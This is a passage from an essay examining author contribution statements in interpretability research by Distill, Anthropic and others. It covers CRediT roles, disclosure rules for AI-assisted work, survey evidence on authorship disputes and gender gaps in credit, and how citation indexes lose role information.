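Both prose statements and CRediT rely on what authors report about themselves. Another objection to prose is that it gives them more room for flattery, but its claims may also be easier to challenge. A co-author can say whether a colleague discovered the first motif, whereas a tick for "investigation" is so broad that almost anyone who worked on the project could defend it.

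The lack of a common format is the strongest reason not to rely on prose alone. As a compromise, Solen and colleagues suggest that authors write freely but use a taxonomy as a guide. They would not make statements compulsory, because some participants regarded them as a chore and others feared they would cause conflict. Their paper describes their own contributions in four formats. Only the prose version explains that Willett joined after the study began because the others realised he had relevant expertise.

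*Making contributions visible* instead adds more structure to CRediT, with records of who worked on each section and figure and when each person joined the project. Readers can also sort the authors by any role. For "Zoom In", these records would have identified who made the diagrams and could have shown that Goh's work came before Cammarata's, but they wouldn't have included what Goh discovered. A team could add that in a sentence of prose beside the CRediT roles, with little effort and without waiting for a new standard.

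### Work done by AI systems

ICMJE does not allow AI systems to be authors because a chatbot cannot take responsibility for a paper's accuracy and integrity, which authorship requires. It says authors should disclose help from AI with writing in the acknowledgments, and describe in the methods section any use of AI to collect data, analyse it or generate figures. In January, ICMJE (2026) added a section to its recommendations, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, which also tells authors not to cite AI as an author and to say which tool they used and why. These rules are for medical journals and do not bind Anthropic.

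CRediT has no role for an AI system. Hosseini and colleagues mention the growing use of AI as one of the ways research has changed since 2015, but their examples treat it as a tool. A person who applies machine learning models to predict outcomes, for instance, gets credit for formal analysis. A tick for software therefore covers both someone who wrote a program by hand and someone who directed an AI system to write it. Authors can explain the difference in a prose statement. Solen and colleagues, for example, wrote that two tools McNutt and Willett had built for writing contribution statements both "made significant use of AI coding".

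## Did the statements help anyone's career?

No published study appears to have examined whether being named in Distill's or Anthropic's contribution statements helped people's careers. The available evidence is indirect and consists of surveys of researchers in other fields, a study of tenure decisions in economics, two public accounts by people who worked on these papers, and what Anthropic tells job applicants. A statement might show a hiring manager that someone has a particular skill, give an engineer without a degree or a first-author paper a public record of their work, or make colleagues more willing to work together again.

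### How evaluators judge contributions

Sauermann and Haeussler's respondents used statements to judge skills but author order to judge how much each person did. A statement should therefore be more useful to a manager who needs someone to run a computing cluster than to a committee deciding how much of a paper to attribute to one person. According to Georgia Tech, statements get much less attention than author order, and junior researchers care about them more than senior ones do. So the people with the most to gain from statements don't usually make hiring decisions.

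The small survey of visualization researchers by Solen and colleagues had similar results. Some participants thought future employers and collaborators might read the statements. One planned to add them to every paper they led, partly to show that their students had ideas of their own. Another had once written down their contributions to argue for first authorship, so a record of work can help a career even if nobody outside the team reads it. But senior researchers in other fields told Solen and colleagues that they had never paid attention to contribution statements. One participant also worried that readers would value some kinds of work more than others, which could affect hiring and tenure. An engineer credited only for infrastructure might get more recognition than before but still look less like a researcher.

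There is better evidence that people's careers suffer when evaluators can't tell who did what. *Gender Differences in Recognition for Group Work* (Sarsons, Gërxhani and colleagues, 2020) studied 613 economists who came up for tenure at 35 leading US departments between 1985 and 2014. Each additional co-authored paper was associated with a 7.4% increase in the probability of tenure for men and 4.7% for women. The gap was smaller for women who wrote with other women. Men and women who wrote mostly alone had similar tenure rates, after adjusting for the quality of their papers.

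These data could not rule out that the women had done less of the joint work, so Sarsons and colleagues also ran experiments. In one, participants saw either two people's separate quiz scores or only their combined score, and predicted how each person would do on later quizzes. When they saw only a combined score on a stereotypically male topic, they expected the woman to do worse than the man. In a second experiment, with human resources staff, differences in credit came largely from beliefs about how well men and women perform.

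Evaluators seem to rely on stereotypes when the record is incomplete, which is a good reason to give them more information. But a contribution statement is weaker evidence than a quiz score, because the team writes it about itself and rarely specifies how much each person did.

### Engineers without the usual credentials

Nelson Elhage came to interpretability from software engineering. In *Transformers for software engineers*, a post on his blog Made of Bugs, he writes that he had also done some reverse engineering of software, which he and his colleagues compare to their research. He had joined Anthropic's interpretability team about a year before the post. The contribution statement in "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" cannot have got him the job, because it describes work he did after joining. It could help him with a later employer, but so could being listed first on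 a well-known paper.

Chris Olah described his career path in *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. He received a Thiel Fellowship, a $100,000 grant for people under 20 to pursue their own projects. Olah thought the endorsement helped him more than the money, because adults who had been unsupportive began to support him once he had it. He also understood machine learning and could draw well enough to illustrate it, which was an unusual combination. Some of the emails that mattered most to him took a week to write.

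Olah's career was also well under way before Distill published its first contribution statements. He was second author on the 2015 article that introduced DeepDream, Google's program for making dreamlike pictures with a neural network. His remark about endorsement is still somewhat relevant to contribution statements, because co-authors endorse a statement by putting their names to it, though this is a weaker endorsement than a competitive grant.

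When the interviewer listed TensorFlow among the projects Olah had helped pioneer, Olah replied that his role in it was "very minor". People easily give well-known researchers too much credit for large projects. A precise contribution statement can correct this even when the researcher doesn't object, which benefits less famous colleagues.

On its current hiring page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, Anthropic tells applicants to put independent research, thoughtful blog posts and open-source work at the top of their résumés. About half of its technical staff had no previous machine learning experience, about half have PhDs, and some never went to college. An earlier version of the page, *Join the team making AI safe*, said that researchers and engineers shared the title "Member of Technical Staff". A shared title may reduce differences in status, but the next employer can learn little from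 it about what someone did, so a contribution statement could be more useful.

Neither page mentions contribution statements. Both say that all of Anthropic's papers have engineers as authors, often as first author, and the earlier page offered this as evidence that engineers have as much influence as anyone else. So the company appealed to author order even when recruiting engineers. However, these are recruitment pages, and neither says how many of the papers have an engineer as first author.

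Such cases can't show what a statement adds. Almost everyone named in one of these statements also co-authored the paper, which may have been widely read, and many worked for Google, OpenAI or Anthropic. They were presumably also capable enough to join the project. Any of these things, rather than the statement, could explain why one of them later got a good job. People who gained nothing from a statement are also less likely to give interviews about their careers.

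### Disputes and later projects

Olah expected fair credit to make people more willing to work together again. Surveys at least show that disputes over credit are common and can end collaborations. *The gendered nature of authorship* (Ni, Smith and colleagues, 2021) analysed answers from 5,575 researchers and found that 53.2% had encountered a disagreement about who should be an author or in what order. The consequence that both men and women reported most often was limited further collaboration. Women had 38% higher odds than men of encountering a dispute about who should be an author, after controlling for discipline and academic status.

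Savchenko and Rosenfeld (2023) found similar figures in *Authorship Conflicts in Academia*, a survey of 752 academics in 93 countries. Nearly half (48.9%) had disagreed with a peer over credit, and 16.3% had disagreed with a PhD adviser. Just over half had at some point demanded more credit than they were first given. In both surveys, only about one in 20 invitees ended up in the results, and people who had been in a dispute may have been more willing to respond.

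Ni and colleagues also found that researchers who discussed authorship, at any stage of a project, had fewer disagreements. This fits Olah's procedure, in which a team agrees on a contribution statement before it discusses author order. But teams that get on well may find it easier to talk about credit, and the survey asked about discussions, not written statements. Avoiding the subject can also hurt researchers. One of Solen's participants wrote their first important paper alone, partly because they were too scared to talk to their supervisors, and later regretted it.

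A statement that covers only authors doesn't help people the team left off the list. Inside Higher Ed reported on research that found women were 13% less likely than their male collaborators to be named on articles, after controlling for factors such as job title. The gap was wider for more heavily cited articles, which would have helped their careers more. It was 20% for articles with 25 citations and not significant for those with none.

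The interpretability papers show people working together repeatedly. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) named Mateusz Piotrowski and Michael Hanna, two participants in the company's fellowship programme, as the developers of a software library, and Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey as their mentors. In 2026, Piotrowski co-wrote the first implementation of the Jacobian lens for a paper that Lindsey supervised. A stranger could learn from these two credits that Piotrowski builds interpretability software, but Lindsey already knew that from mentoring him, so the 2025 credit may have had no part in the second collaboration.

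### Distill's closing essay

Distill's founders believed that explanations, visualizations and interactive articles suffered because institutions did not see them as real publications. They thought that if a journal published this work, its authors could receive the usual academic rewards, and more people would produce it.

By July 2021, Distill's editors no longer believed this. In their closing essay they wrote that more liberal institutions took good articles seriously wherever they appeared, while conservative ones were not persuaded by the journal. They also decided that the lack of a venue was a smaller obstacle than the great effort and unusual combination of scientific and design skills that articles like theirs required.

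This was the editors' impression from running the journal, and they gave no data on hiring or promotion. They were judging the journal and did not assess contribution statements, though they ended the essay with one of their own. The journal was meant to make an unusual article count as a publication, while a contribution statement tells readers what each person did for it. An institution that ignores interactive articles is unlikely to read their credits, but one that takes such articles seriously might find the credits useful, and nothing in the essay suggests otherwise.

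The editors also had trouble getting credit for their own work. They called the time they spent improving early articles "invisible effort" and compared it to writing a short article of their own. They did this on top of their regular jobs, and several burned out. They thought co-authorship would have been a healthy reward in many ways, if not for the conflict of interest.

Letting another editor decide whether to publish would not have fully solved this, because critics already complained that Distill published too many articles by its editors. Distill had held back several such articles for that reason, even though the team thought readers would value them. Authors could have described an editor's work in the contribution statement without making the editor an author. The work would still have been visible, and the editor would have had a smaller stake in publication than an author, though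 probably also a smaller reward.

### Citations and indexes

A contribution statement usually appears only on the page where it was published. Holcombe, Kovacs and colleagues (2020), in *Documenting contributions to scholarly articles using CRediT and tenzing*, note that researchers traditionally get career credit according to their place in the author list. Citation databases also use that list, so a paragraph about who built the software doesn't change anyone's citation record. As a result, arbitrary features of the list can affect careers. *Faculty appointments and the record of scholarship* cites a finding that in economics, where authors are usually listed alphabetically, people with surnames early in the alphabet are more likely to get tenure in a top department.

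*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, shortens Anthropic's 27 authors to "Ameisen et al." in the text. Its reference list includes all 27 names but doesn't mark the core contributors or give anyone's role. It also lists one engineer as "Ben Thompson, T." in one entry and "Thompson, T. Ben" in the next, which a program that counts publications could mistake for two people.

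Distill's closing essay is an even worse case. According to its contribution statement, Olah, Nick Cammarata, Sam Greydanus and Janelle Tam drafted it, but the recommended citation lists the author's surname as "Team" and first name as "Editorial".

More readers probably see a mark in the author list than a contribution statement, because the mark is next to the names at the top of the page. But it gives much less information, and as the Goodfire example shows, it can disappear when someone cites the paper.

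### Use by other interpretability groups

Credit helps a career more if the next employer understands it. Other interpretability groups use similar marks, so someone moving between them would not have to explain what "core contributor" means in general, though its meaning on a particular paper is less clear.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) marks four of its eight authors as core contributors. All four work at Goodfire, and the other authors are independent or affiliated with MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The paper also marks the second and third authors as equal contributors. Goodfire's practice seems to vary from paper to paper. Its replication of circuit tracing distinguishes co-first authors from core contributors but has no contribution statement, whereas its November 2026 paper on neurons has a contributions section.

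Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues used another method in a report on circuit research, giving many sections their own bylines. The report is hosted by Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of language models, and its 18 authors came from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind. The bylines show, for example, that Stepan Shabalin, Piotrowski, Curt Tigges, Jack Merullo and Gonçalo Paulo were responsible for the section on training transcoders, the substitute components used to trace circuits. Eleven of the 18 also have the core contributor mark, which is less distinctive here than on Anthropic's 2026 paper, where only three of 16 had it.

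Section bylines are easy to notice and show what subject each person worked on, but they suit writing and experiments better than infrastructure. Anthropic's 2025 announcement identifies Johnny Lin as the lead of Neuronpedia, but Lin is last in the report's author list and has no core mark. Users had generated more than 7,000 circuit diagrams on Neuronpedia, according to the report. The mark may refer only to work on the report, but a reader who relied on it would not learn that Lin led the platform.
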